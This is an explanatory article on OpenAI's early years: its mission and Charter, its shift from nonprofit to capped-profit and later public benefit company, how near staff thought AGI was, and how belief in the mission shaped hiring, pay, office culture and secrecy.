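# Belief in AGI at OpenAI: the mission, the slogans and rituals, and their effect on safety

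## What was OpenAI in its early years, and what was its mission?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. It was valued at $852 billion by the time of a trial over its origins in the spring of 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). For its first few years it was a research laboratory with no commercial product, and as late as March 2019 it employed only about 100 people. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, loosely, a machine that can do most of the work people do. Nobody had built one, and researchers still disagreed about whether anyone could, according to Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020).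 Many of the people who joined OpenAI thought that somebody would, and the founders drew up a legal structure and a statement of principles to prepare for it.

### From nonprofit to capped profit

After months of planning, the founders announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015, during a machine-learning conference in Montreal. According to Fast Company, a meeting at a Silicon Valley hotel that July brought in many of the early staff. In the founding post, OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit that would develop "digital intelligence" for the good of humanity, without any need to earn a return. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, already one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, became research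 director. Dario Amodei joined later and was research director by early 2020, according to Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism*. He then left to co-found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The donors together pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. AP's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported that Musk contributed $38 million in those years. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the founding post, wrote that the history of AI made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. When it did, they wrote, the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They promised to share any patents and to encourage researchers to publish.

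The cost of computers became an obstacle to that plan. In 2017, the team was training programs to play the video game Dota 2 and found that results depended heavily on how large an experiment the hardware could run. That July, Sutskever told Musk that the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion in total. OpenAI had 55 staff at the time, and $10 billion was ten times what its donors had pledged.

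Musk and the others agreed over the summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, but they disagreed over who would control it. In the emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him, Musk asked for more than half of the equity and initial control of the board. OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever turned him down in September, writing that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Such an argument in a letter about share ownership makes sense only if both sides thought the company might end up owning an AGI. Musk answered that he would stop funding them unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit. By OpenAI's account he then proposed folding the laboratory into Tesla, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. The emails are evidence, but OpenAI,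 as a party to the lawsuit, chose which to publish and blacked out passages. Musk says the others turned a charity into a business.

A year after he left, in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a hybrid it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it and earn a return up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the original nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money so, in TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes, and those members could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their stakes. OpenAI also said it was focusing "exclusively"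 on research, with no commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as a way to deliver on the promise of AGI. OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its technology instead of building products. Microsoft would be its preferred partner, but OpenAI would license only technology "short of A.G.I." (Fortune, 2019). Brockman defended the arrangement to Fortune, saying that licensing paid for the research and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against the mission.

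In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. OpenAI reports in *Our structure* that when the change closed, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation still controls the company through voting rights that let it appoint the directors, but it no longer has a claim to all the profit above a cap.

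### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk's departure. It fits on a page and is still on OpenAI's website. Hao reported that managers later tied employees' pay to it. The Charter opens with the mission. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. The Charter then sets out four principles.

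Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in somebody else's interest, and directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Humanity cannot sue to enforce such a duty, so the commitment was mostly moral until the 2019 papers gave it some contractual force. OpenAI expected the duty to be hard to keep. It wrote that it would need "substantial resources" and would work to minimise conflicts of interest, which is a weaker promise than to avoid them entirely.

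In the second principle, "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits itself to research on making AGI safe and to spreading that research among other laboratories. It fears that the last stage of AGI development will turn into a race in which nobody has time for precautions. It therefore promises that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This stop-and-assist clause is the best-known sentence in the document. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

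In the clause, OpenAI offers in advance to drop out of a race. But its own leaders would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, and nobody outside the company would have a say. The two-year figure is a forecast, and well-informed people can differ by decades on it. A laboratory that believes it is ahead, or that its rivals are careless, never has to act. The clause also doesn't promise that OpenAI will slow down if it is in the lead.

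OpenAI repeated its promise to stop competing in 2019, when it said it would merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors got nothing. It is less certain that it could have done so. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker report, the merger commitment was Amodei's top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations, and as the deal closed he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. The claim comes from Amodei's own notes, and he now runs a competitor, so it deserves some caution until the contract is public. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of five principles under the same mission sentence, without the promise to stop competing. Altman writes only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

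Under "Technical leadership", however, OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The same short document therefore contains both a warning about racing and a reason to stay in front, and an employee could in good faith treat either one as its main point.

The last principle, "Cooperative orientation", commits OpenAI to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods, which at the time meant publishing most of its research. OpenAI added that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Its founding post, about two years earlier, had strongly encouraged researchers to publish, with no such warning.

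### What OpenAI means by AGI

The AI systems of 2015 were narrow. A program that could play chess, for example, could not also label photographs. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Such a system would do most kinds of paid work without a person directing each step. The definition depends only on results, not on whether the system is conscious or thinks the way a person does.

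This definition is hard to measure. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the answers would differ. A system that outdid every lawyer, programmer and banker would cover a large share of wages but a much smaller share of workers. If physical work counts, software would need a capable robot to qualify. It is also unclear whether the system has to beat the average employee or the best in the trade. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task is worth less and value shifts towards whatever people still do better, so the target can move away as systems approach it. Ordinary tests of AI are little help because they mostly consist of questions with known answers, while a job can involve months of deciding what needs doing.

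OpenAI has also described AGI in more than one way. In its post on the Microsoft deal, OpenAI (2019) called AGI a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one human, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine could fit that description and be unable to do construction work, while another could outperform ordinary staff in most jobs without reaching world-expert level in any of them. The definition had practical consequences in 2019, because Microsoft's licensing rights covered only technology short of AGI and the stop-and-assist clause depended on someone being close to building it.

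### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about daily life in the early company comes from one reporter, Hao. She wrote the 2020 profile after three days in OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former staff and others. Her November 2023 article for The Atlantic, written with Charlie Warzel, drew on ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. For her 2025 book "Empire of AI" she spoke to more than 90 current and former OpenAI people and used internal memos and chat messages, according to The Nation (2025), though the company gave her little direct access. The three publications are not independent accounts, because they share an author and quite possibly some sources.

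When a company lets a reporter in, the reporter can describe the atmosphere and how people talk, but the company has some control over what the reporter sees. Many of Hao's sources in 2020 asked for anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. Anonymous sources can report things nobody would say on the record, and when several of them describe the same event, it probably happened. But readers cannot check who was in the room or who left on bad terms, and such interviews are a poor guide to how common a feeling was. They also do not settle what the mission was for. Big Think, introducing an interview with Hao, says the mission functioned as a marketing ploy, even if the fear behind it was genuine, but someone with the same interviews could reject that interpretation.

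Court records are stronger on documents and dates. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk all testified in Musk's suit, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes a private journal entry from November 2017 in which Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim commitment to a nonprofit structure if it meant to become a benefit corporation months later. But a trial covers only what the claims require. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out that, according to the verdict form, the jury never reached the allegations themselves. OpenAI denies ever promising to stay a nonprofit, and Musk has said he will appeal.

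Steven Adler, who worked on safety research at OpenAI between 2020 and 2024, told Fast Company that the company says nobody should deploy superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at today's level of understanding, but also says that building it is the top priority. He called this a "concerning combination of beliefs". He was speaking after he had left the company, and from the perspective of one team.

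Company statements show what OpenAI wanted the public to read at a given date, but they reveal little about what staff believed. Their wording also changes, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces the changes to the mission through the company's tax filings. The founding post exists in two versions. The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, says AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's own site has only "as possible". OpenAI may have edited its page, or the institute may have received a different draft.

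## How near did OpenAI's early staff think AGI was, and why?

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and the vote is the only rough measurement of how near they thought it was. Hao reported in her February 2020 profile that half the lab bet AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. She added that estimates differed widely and that most people saw the vote as a fun way to bond.

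### What the vote can show

Half the lab was perhaps fifty or sixty people. Hao did not report the turnout, the wording of the question or the spread of the answers. The wording matters because people who picture AGI differently will name different dates. Colleagues who vote together also tend to influence each other's answers, and nobody lost money or reputation by being wrong. But the staff were voting for their own amusement, not for investors, so they had less reason to exaggerate than the company had in its public statements.

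Researchers outside OpenAI expected a longer wait. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* combined the 352 replies into a forecast that gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061, roughly 26 years later than the midpoint at OpenAI.

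Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because "every task" is a higher bar than the Charter's "most economically valuable work". The survey answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all jobs, which is nearly the same thing, the date for a 50% chance moved out to about 120 years away. But the researchers they surveyed also gave a 10% chance of machines beating humans at every task within nine years, so short timelines were not unheard of in the field. OpenAI was unusual because a minority opinion among AI researchers was the middle opinion among its staff.

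### The argument from scale

In the 2010s, some researchers thought that AGI would mostly require bigger neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers). Others thought that neural networks would hit a limit and that AGI would require a new technique.

OpenAI's research director, Sutskever, at first thought that building AI would take new ideas as well as more computing power. In February 2016, Musk wrote to him, surprised that the field was taking so long to get machines to understand concepts, which didn't sound "super hard". Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several problems. Machines also had to learn without labelled examples, carry what they learned from one task to another, and keep learning over a lifetime, and the field was doing "pretty badly with language". He wrote that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key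 ideas", and that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than good people.

By July 12, 2017, Sutskever had a different argument, which he set out in the email to Musk and Brockman that put the hardware for AGI at under $10 billion. He thought AI researchers had failed for so long because their computers were too slow. Their failures were therefore not good evidence that the problem itself was hard, though people usually judge difficulty that way. Neural networks were among the field's earliest ideas, and in his view the previous five years had shown that they were right all along. He had helped to show this in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that beat older methods by a wide margin.

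He then claimed that breakthroughs consistently came from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If training takes longer, researchers struggle to keep the details in mind and improve by trial and error. If it takes less time, they switch to a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits how large a model anybody will seriously work on, and so what anybody can discover. With a computer a hundred times faster, a researcher could run an experiment a hundred times larger in the same time.

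In 2017, laboratories were becoming able to speed up a single big experiment by using more chips. Until then, Google could use its huge stock of chips to run more experiments than a university, but not to run one big experiment faster. In an update to Musk a month earlier, Sutskever had written that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that researchers had recently become able to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment. He estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

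In the July email he also expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four to five years, a total increase of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", as long as somebody had the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. On his fastest schedule, AGI would arrive between 2023 and 2025, about a decade before the midpoint of the 2020 vote.

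The email doesn't include a calculation behind the $10 billion. Its immediate request was much smaller, an increase from 600 graphics chips (GPUs) to 5,000 for at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over a year.

The weakest step in the argument is from hardware to algorithms. Sutskever admitted that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas", such as how to make a system curious or make it look for underlying causes as a scientist does. He trusted that researchers with enough hardware would find them, "just like physicists would quickly figure out how the universe works" with a big enough particle accelerator. But nobody knows how big that accelerator would have to be, and he was estimating the price of the equivalent machine for AGI in a message to the man he hoped would pay for the chips. The history he relied on was also short, and it came mostly from tasks with a clear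 score, such as labelling photographs. It is much harder to score a machine on whether it thinks like a scientist.

### Dota and the language models

OpenAI's staff could cite its work on the video game Dota 2 as evidence that AGI was near. OpenAI trained its program by self-play, in which copies of the program played against each other. The opponent improved along with the program, so the training got harder without anyone having to design the lessons. Sutskever called this getting "something out of nothing" and listed it as a key path to AGI. On August 11, 2017, the program beat the world's best players in one-on-one games, and that night Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. In April 2019, a version that played the full five-a-side game beat the reigning world champions after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

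The bot's improvement was strong evidence to anyone who already thought that size was what mattered, because much of it came from more computing and more practice. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a game has fixed rules and a winner, and a program can play it any number of times, none of which is true of an accountant's job. In July 2017, Sutskever had also reported that human players could still beat the bot by "playing weirdly".

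Language models gave OpenAI a better argument that AGI was near. In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that trains efficiently across many chips. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter commenting on a feature by the Wired writer Steven Levy, Sutskever saw its value at once, while his colleague Alec Radford kept working on a model that could generate text. In 2018, OpenAI released the first GPT, which it had trained to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with more than ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It could summarise and translate a little, although nobody had trained it specifically for either.

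In January 2020, a few weeks before Hao's profile, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI turned this impression into a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next word, across models of very different sizes. As long as there was enough training text, the loss L fell with the number of parameters N along a smooth curve:

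L ∝ N^(−0.076)

The exponent means that every tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss by about 16%. The loss also fell smoothly with more text and more computing. An engineer could now roughly predict a model's performance before paying to train it. Such predictions are rare in research and useful to anyone asking for a larger budget.

The formula only covers how well a model predicts words, though. It does not give the loss at which a model could run a company or do a nurse's job, and there may be no such number. A believer also had to assume that better prediction would keep leading to broader ability. GPT-2 was some evidence for that, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, was more.

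The argument for expecting AGI changed a lot in three years. In July 2017, Sutskever expected somebody to find the right algorithm in a "competitive multiagent simulation", something like the Dota project on a larger scale, and he mentioned chatbots only in passing. By 2020 the best reason for optimism at OpenAI was a program trained on text. The staff seem to have been no less confident about reaching AGI. They may have been right about the general principle and flexible about the details, or they may have been confident before they had good arguments.

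The Algorithmic Bridge argues that people who lived through those years gained a conviction that outsiders can't share, and so ended up in a bubble. This is a commentator imagining other people's feelings, not testimony, but it is a believable account of how the belief grew. Somebody who has seen several predicted improvements arrive will trust the next prediction, whether or not the trend will continue.

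### Who joined, and who doubted

The early staff were also a self-selected group. Altman said in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025) that the pitch to recruits was "just come build AGI", and that this was so heretical at the time that it filtered out 99% of the world. He said in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* that people in the field "weren't allowed to say" they were going after AGI. By his account, the filter left only talented and original people. But it also favored people who already believed in AGI, so their views are weak evidence about how near it was.

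Lower pay made the filter stronger. According to Brockman's notes on salaries from February 2016, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, the founding team's first offers were $175,000 a year, and the founders added $100,000 the day after the launch. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and one team member had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. People who give up that much money probably mean what they say. Their exact beliefs are less clear, since a researcher could take the pay cut for the colleagues, the freedom to publish or the nonprofit mission while thinking AGI was fifty years off.

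In August 2026, Altman reportedly claimed that the world had about 50 serious believers in AGI in the early days and that OpenAI attracted about 45 of them. The claim is poorly attested. Infobae's long report on his interview that month with the podcaster David Senra, in which he spoke at length about the company's early years, does not include it.

Even if he said exactly that, it would be a founder's flattering memory of events a decade earlier. The number 50 also appeared in May 2015, when Altman first proposed the laboratory to Musk and wrote that they could get "many of the top ~50" people to work on it. He meant the best researchers, not everyone who believed in AGI. The founders' emails make 45 out of 50 hard to accept, because they treated Google's DeepMind as a better-staffed rival chasing the same goal. Musk told Brockman in 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress".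 DeepMind could not have been such a rival if only five people outside OpenAI believed in AGI. The claim is better read as a sign that the founders saw themselves as a small group that had recruited most of the people who mattered.

Some staff also had doubts, and half the lab did not bet on AGI within 15 years even after all this filtering. Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that a decade earlier he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it themselves, Fortune reported. That is also a late recollection, and it is in some tension with his 2015 email, which proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" because he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing it. But he could have thought AI was inevitable and still far away, and superintelligence is a more distant target than AGI.

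Early staff could be sure that somebody would build AGI and still not know how to start. Altman told Senra that when the founding team met in Brockman's apartment for its first day of work, the energy in the room collapsed very quickly because nobody knew what to do.

### How the forecasts have fared

Sutskever's two 2017 emails contain several dated forecasts, so readers can check them.

| What Sutskever expected | By | What happened |
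|---|---|---|
| Win at one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | OpenAI's program beat the best players in August 2017 |
| A complete fix for adversarial examples (images with tiny changes that fool a network) | End of August 2017 | Researchers still have no complete fix |
| A robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube or does a similar trick | December 2017 | OpenAI showed the cube in October 2019, and the hand often failed |
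| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | It was nowhere near |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | Open problems began to fall to AI around the middle of the 2020s |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of a world final in September 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | GPT-3 came close that summer, and ChatGPT arrived in November 2022 |

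He was often right about what would happen but wrong about when, usually by two to six years. The order was also wrong. Robotics was supposed to be finished first or nearly first, but OpenAI gave up its robotics project when it started on GPT-3, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of the July 2026 podcast. Language, which Sutskever had called a weak spot in 2016, moved fastest. The overnight arrival of AGI predicted for 2023 to 2025 did not happen, as no system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work by the end of 2025.

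A sceptic in 2017 could have pointed out all the missing ideas and still badly underestimated how far the approach would go. Expert opinion has since moved towards OpenAI's. When Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, the 50% date had come forward to 2047. The staff's own midpoint of 2035 is still years away, so it is too early to judge their vote.

The early cost estimates were further off than the predicted dates. In late 2025, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reported that OpenAI planned to spend well over a trillion dollars on infrastructure in five years, more than a hundred times the 2017 figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because much of that hardware will answer questions from ChatGPT's users, while Sutskever's estimate covered only building an AGI. But Altman told Senra that the build-out was the most expensive infrastructure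 project in history, and 茄子 reports him admitting that OpenAI had seriously underestimated how much computing it would need. He also attributed much of the company's progress between 2016 and 2018 to luck.

Sutskever no longer thinks size is enough. His belief in AGI did not weaken at OpenAI. When he addressed a group of new researchers in the summer of 2023, he had long thought AGI inevitable, according to Slashdot's summary of an extract from "Empire of AI" in The Atlantic. He left in 2024 and co-founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do, so they cope badly with situations unlike their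 training. He had already included this problem in his 2017 list of missing ideas, and had raised a version of it in his 2016 reply to Musk.

Not everybody accepts this. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, which quoted him, found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Brockman, who received the 2017 email and still helps to run OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they can go all the way to AGI. Each man's company now has a strategy that depends on his being right.

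Patel also asked Sutskever how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman. He said 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. In 2017 his earliest date had been six years away.

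## How did the Charter enter hiring, pay and daily talk?

OpenAI hired for belief in AGI before it had a Charter. Altman told Steven Levy of Wired that in 2015 he recruited only people who took AGI seriously. OpenAI published the Charter in 2018, describing it as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the company. A little over a year later, managers were using it to judge staff.

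### Hiring believers

Levy profiled the company for Wired in 2023 and asked several senior executives whether someone could work there comfortably without believing that AGI was coming and that its arrival would be one of the greatest moments in human history. Most of them didn't think so, and wondered why a nonbeliever would want the job. OpenAI had about 500 employees by then, and the executives assumed that nonbelievers had chosen not to join. Altman thought that anyone who was hired would inevitably come to believe. Levy wrote that it would be unfair to call OpenAI a cult, though he also called its staff fanatical about their goal.

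The executives were talking about whether doubters would be comfortable at OpenAI, not about a hiring rule. Levy doesn't report that OpenAI turned anyone away for doubting AGI, and executives may not know about doubts their staff keep to themselves. His question also combined two beliefs, and a safety researcher might hold only one of them, thinking AGI very likely but expecting it to end badly.

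The Charter's standard was looser than the one the executives described. In the Charter, OpenAI says that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain", so a researcher who expected AGI in 2070 could have accepted every line. Judging by Levy's interviews, that researcher would still have felt out of place in the office.

The mission also helped OpenAI compete for people when rivals could pay them more. In an April 2025 brief in Musk's lawsuit, twelve former employees said that OpenAI had often used its nonprofit structure as a recruiting tool. They also said that Altman told an all-staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount" for putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit. The signatories opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure, so they had a reason to stress how much the old structure had meant to them. But their account fits the early salaries, which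 only make sense if recruits valued something besides money.

### The Charter on the pay scale

In her February 2020 profile, Hao called the Charter "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it". She had seen the spreadsheet tab behind this claim, titled "Unified Technical Ladder". Technology companies commonly sort engineers into numbered levels, describe what they expect at each level, and pay higher levels more. OpenAI introduced its new pay structure in mid-2019, soon after it became a capped-profit company. OpenAI's ladder had columns for things like engineering expertise and research direction, and the last column listed the company's cultural expectations for each level.

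At level 3, the entry in that column was "You understand and internalize the OpenAI charter." At level 5, employees had to make sure that their own and their team-mates' projects were consistent with it. At level 7, they were responsible for "upholding and improving the charter" and for holding others in the organisation accountable for doing the same.

Junior staff therefore had to absorb the Charter, more senior staff had to apply it, and the most senior of the three groups had to enforce it. Absorption is the hardest of these to check, because a manager can see only whether someone talks as if they have internalised a document. So an ambitious newcomer had a financial reason to speak the language of the mission whether or not they believed in it. At level 5 a manager could at least look at the person's projects. But an engineer could defend almost any project that made OpenAI's models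 stronger by citing the Charter's principle of technical leadership, and a colleague could object to the same project by citing its principle of long-term safety.

Pay depended on the Charter only "in part", and the profile doesn't give the weight of the culture column relative to the others. Nor does it mention anyone who missed a rise for failing to absorb the mission. Managers may have considered that column carefully, or they may have ticked it for everybody. The wording is well attested, because Hao quoted from the document itself, but there is no such evidence of its effect on salaries.

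The partnership agreement behind employees' stakes also mentioned the Charter, and holders of those stakes had accepted that the mission came first. OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 quotes the agreement's cover sheet, which names the Charter's principles alongside the mission and says it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". In principle, an engineer promoted for upholding the Charter could later lose money if OpenAI followed it and, for instance, stopped competing with a rival in order to help it.

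That warning looks rather different now that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees hold an average of about $1.5 million each in stock, according to Fortune (2026). Altman owns no equity and took a salary of $76,001 in 2024. OpenAI hasn't published its current ladder, so outsiders can't tell whether the Charter column is still there. The mission does remain in the recruiting language. In an advert for a job setting pay in the sales organisation, *Compensation Business Partner, GTM*, the company promises compensation "aligned with OpenAI's mission to scale intelligently and ethically". The stated mission, which the advert quotes one sentence earlier, doesn't mention scaling.

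### Talking about the mission

Hao arrived at OpenAI's San Francisco office on August 7, 2019, about two weeks after Microsoft announced its investment. Brockman met her and said the company had never given anyone so much access. Over lunch, he recited the Charter "like scripture," in Hao's phrase, to explain one aspect of the company after another. Partway through, he volunteered that he knew the lines because he had spent a lot of time getting them exactly right, not because he had read them before the meeting.

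The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) noted how much religious language Hao's profile used and compared the Charter to religious texts, which people can twist to fit a new story. But the religious language was Hao's. Brockman's own explanation was that he remembered the Charter's sentences because he was an author of it, which is weak evidence that he revered them.

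Hao asked Brockman how OpenAI could compete to reach AGI first without compromising safety. He called this an important balancing act and said the Charter contained the company's best shot at it. When she asked how OpenAI would distribute the benefits evenly, he compared AGI to a utility and added that it was all subject to the Charter. But the Charter doesn't settle how to strike the balance, and his answers repeated OpenAI's promises without explaining how it would keep them.

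On the same visit, Hao talked with Brockman and Sutskever about why AGI was worth billions of dollars, a conversation she described at more length in "Empire of AI". Brockman said AGI could help solve complex problems that were out of reach of humans, and his two examples were climate change and medicine. He told her about a friend with a rare disorder who had gone from specialist to specialist in search of an answer. AGI, he said, would combine all the specialists' knowledge, so a patient like his friend would no longer have to go from one to the next.

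Hao asked why this required AGI and not just AI. The question was fair, because a program that recognised rare diseases would have helped Brockman's friend without being AGI. Climate change raises a different problem for his argument. People already know many ways to cut emissions, and the delays come largely from cost and politics, which a cleverer scientist wouldn't necessarily remove. AGI might still help, for example by inventing cheaper energy. But to justify the spending, Brockman and Sutskever needed the stronger claim that general intelligence was a better use of the money than working on these problems directly.

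OpenAI's staff did not agree on what they were building. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled people joking in the early days that every employee would give a different account of what AGI was and what the company was trying to do. She argued that such vague terms left the mission open to ideological interpretation. The vagueness also made it easier to move up the lower pay levels, since two people could both internalise the Charter and mean different things by "AGI".

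Despite this, Hao found an unusually uniform culture. Nearly all full-time employees had to work from the same office, so Jack Clark, the policy director, split his time between San Francisco and Washington. He told her he agreed with the rule because lunches with colleagues kept everyone on the same page. Staff worked long hours, talked about their jobs through meals and went to many of the same parties. They joked in the vocabulary of machine learning, asking each other what they were "optimizing for". Hao conceded that other AI researchers do this too, but people who knew OpenAI told her that its employees, more than others, treated the research as their identity.

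Brockman's wedding is her most striking example. In November 2019, he married his girlfriend, Anna, in the office, in front of flowers arranged in the shape of the company's logo. Sutskever officiated, and a robot hand carried the rings. Brockman was not a typical employee, and some of the staff no doubt thought less about the company outside work. But the wedding does show how little he separated the company from the rest of his life, and he was the executive who explained the Charter to visitors.

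The later rituals, including a chant about AGI, developed in this setting. In 2023, Levy listened to conversations in the office café, and the researchers seemed to him more excited about building AGI than about making it safe.

### Secrecy and loyalty

On an earlier visit, a little over a year after OpenAI's founding, Levy had breakfast with Brockman and walked him back to the company's office. Brockman brought him a T-shirt but didn't let him past the vestibule. The company had about 25 employees and was still promising openness.

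In 2020, Hao wrote that OpenAI was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees". She thought competition and the need for money had worn away its founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. In one of her examples, OpenAI's leaders kept interns out of an all-company meeting where they announced a large new project they considered the most promising way to AGI. She also quoted an internal document that recommended changing OpenAI's tone toward other machine-learning researchers, so that it would "only antagonize them when we intentionally choose to".

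According to "Empire of AI", she later learned that Clark had warned staff on Slack not to talk to her outside the conversations the company had approved, and that the security guard had received her photograph with instructions to look out for her.

The Charter's warning about publishing less gave employees a respectable reason for some of this, since a researcher who kept quiet about a powerful new model could believe that the mission required it. It is a stretch to apply that reasoning to a reporter's photograph, and even more of one to apply it to a plan for managing other scientists' opinions.

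After the profile came out, Altman sent the staff an email, which Hao quotes in her book, calling the article "clearly bad" though "not catastrophic". He accepted as fair the criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, but his remedy was to adjust the public messaging. He thought it was good that the company had been flexible enough to restructure and to tighten confidentiality "in order to achieve our mission as we learn more", and he suggested waiting a few weeks before stressing its commitment to its original principles. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and the company had already opened an investigation.

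The email is good evidence of how the mission worked in an argument between management and staff. Altman did not deny the changes that Hao had described, but presented them as necessary for the mission. That defence is always available for a future goal, because nobody can yet show that secrecy or investors' money didn't help to reach it. A leader would normally be angry about a leak and might well write to calm staff. But an employee who had taken the Charter as a promise of openness would have learned that the leak troubled Altman more than the gap it exposed between that promise and the company's conduct. Hao is the only source for the email's text. She told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to her book, apart from a post in which Altman alluded to it shortly before publication.

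Loyalty came up again in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that worked on controlling superintelligence. He has said that a company lawyer questioned him before the firing and asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. This is his side of the story, which the blogger thezvi points readers to in *OpenAI #8*, a digest of the month's disputes.

### Could staff use the Charter against their leaders?

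Organizations commonly hire and pay people for their commitment to a mission. A hospice wouldn't want a manager who is indifferent to the dying, and Amazon assesses both candidates and employees against a list of leadership principles. People who agree on a purpose need less supervision. A laboratory that said its work could change the world would naturally hire people who believed it.

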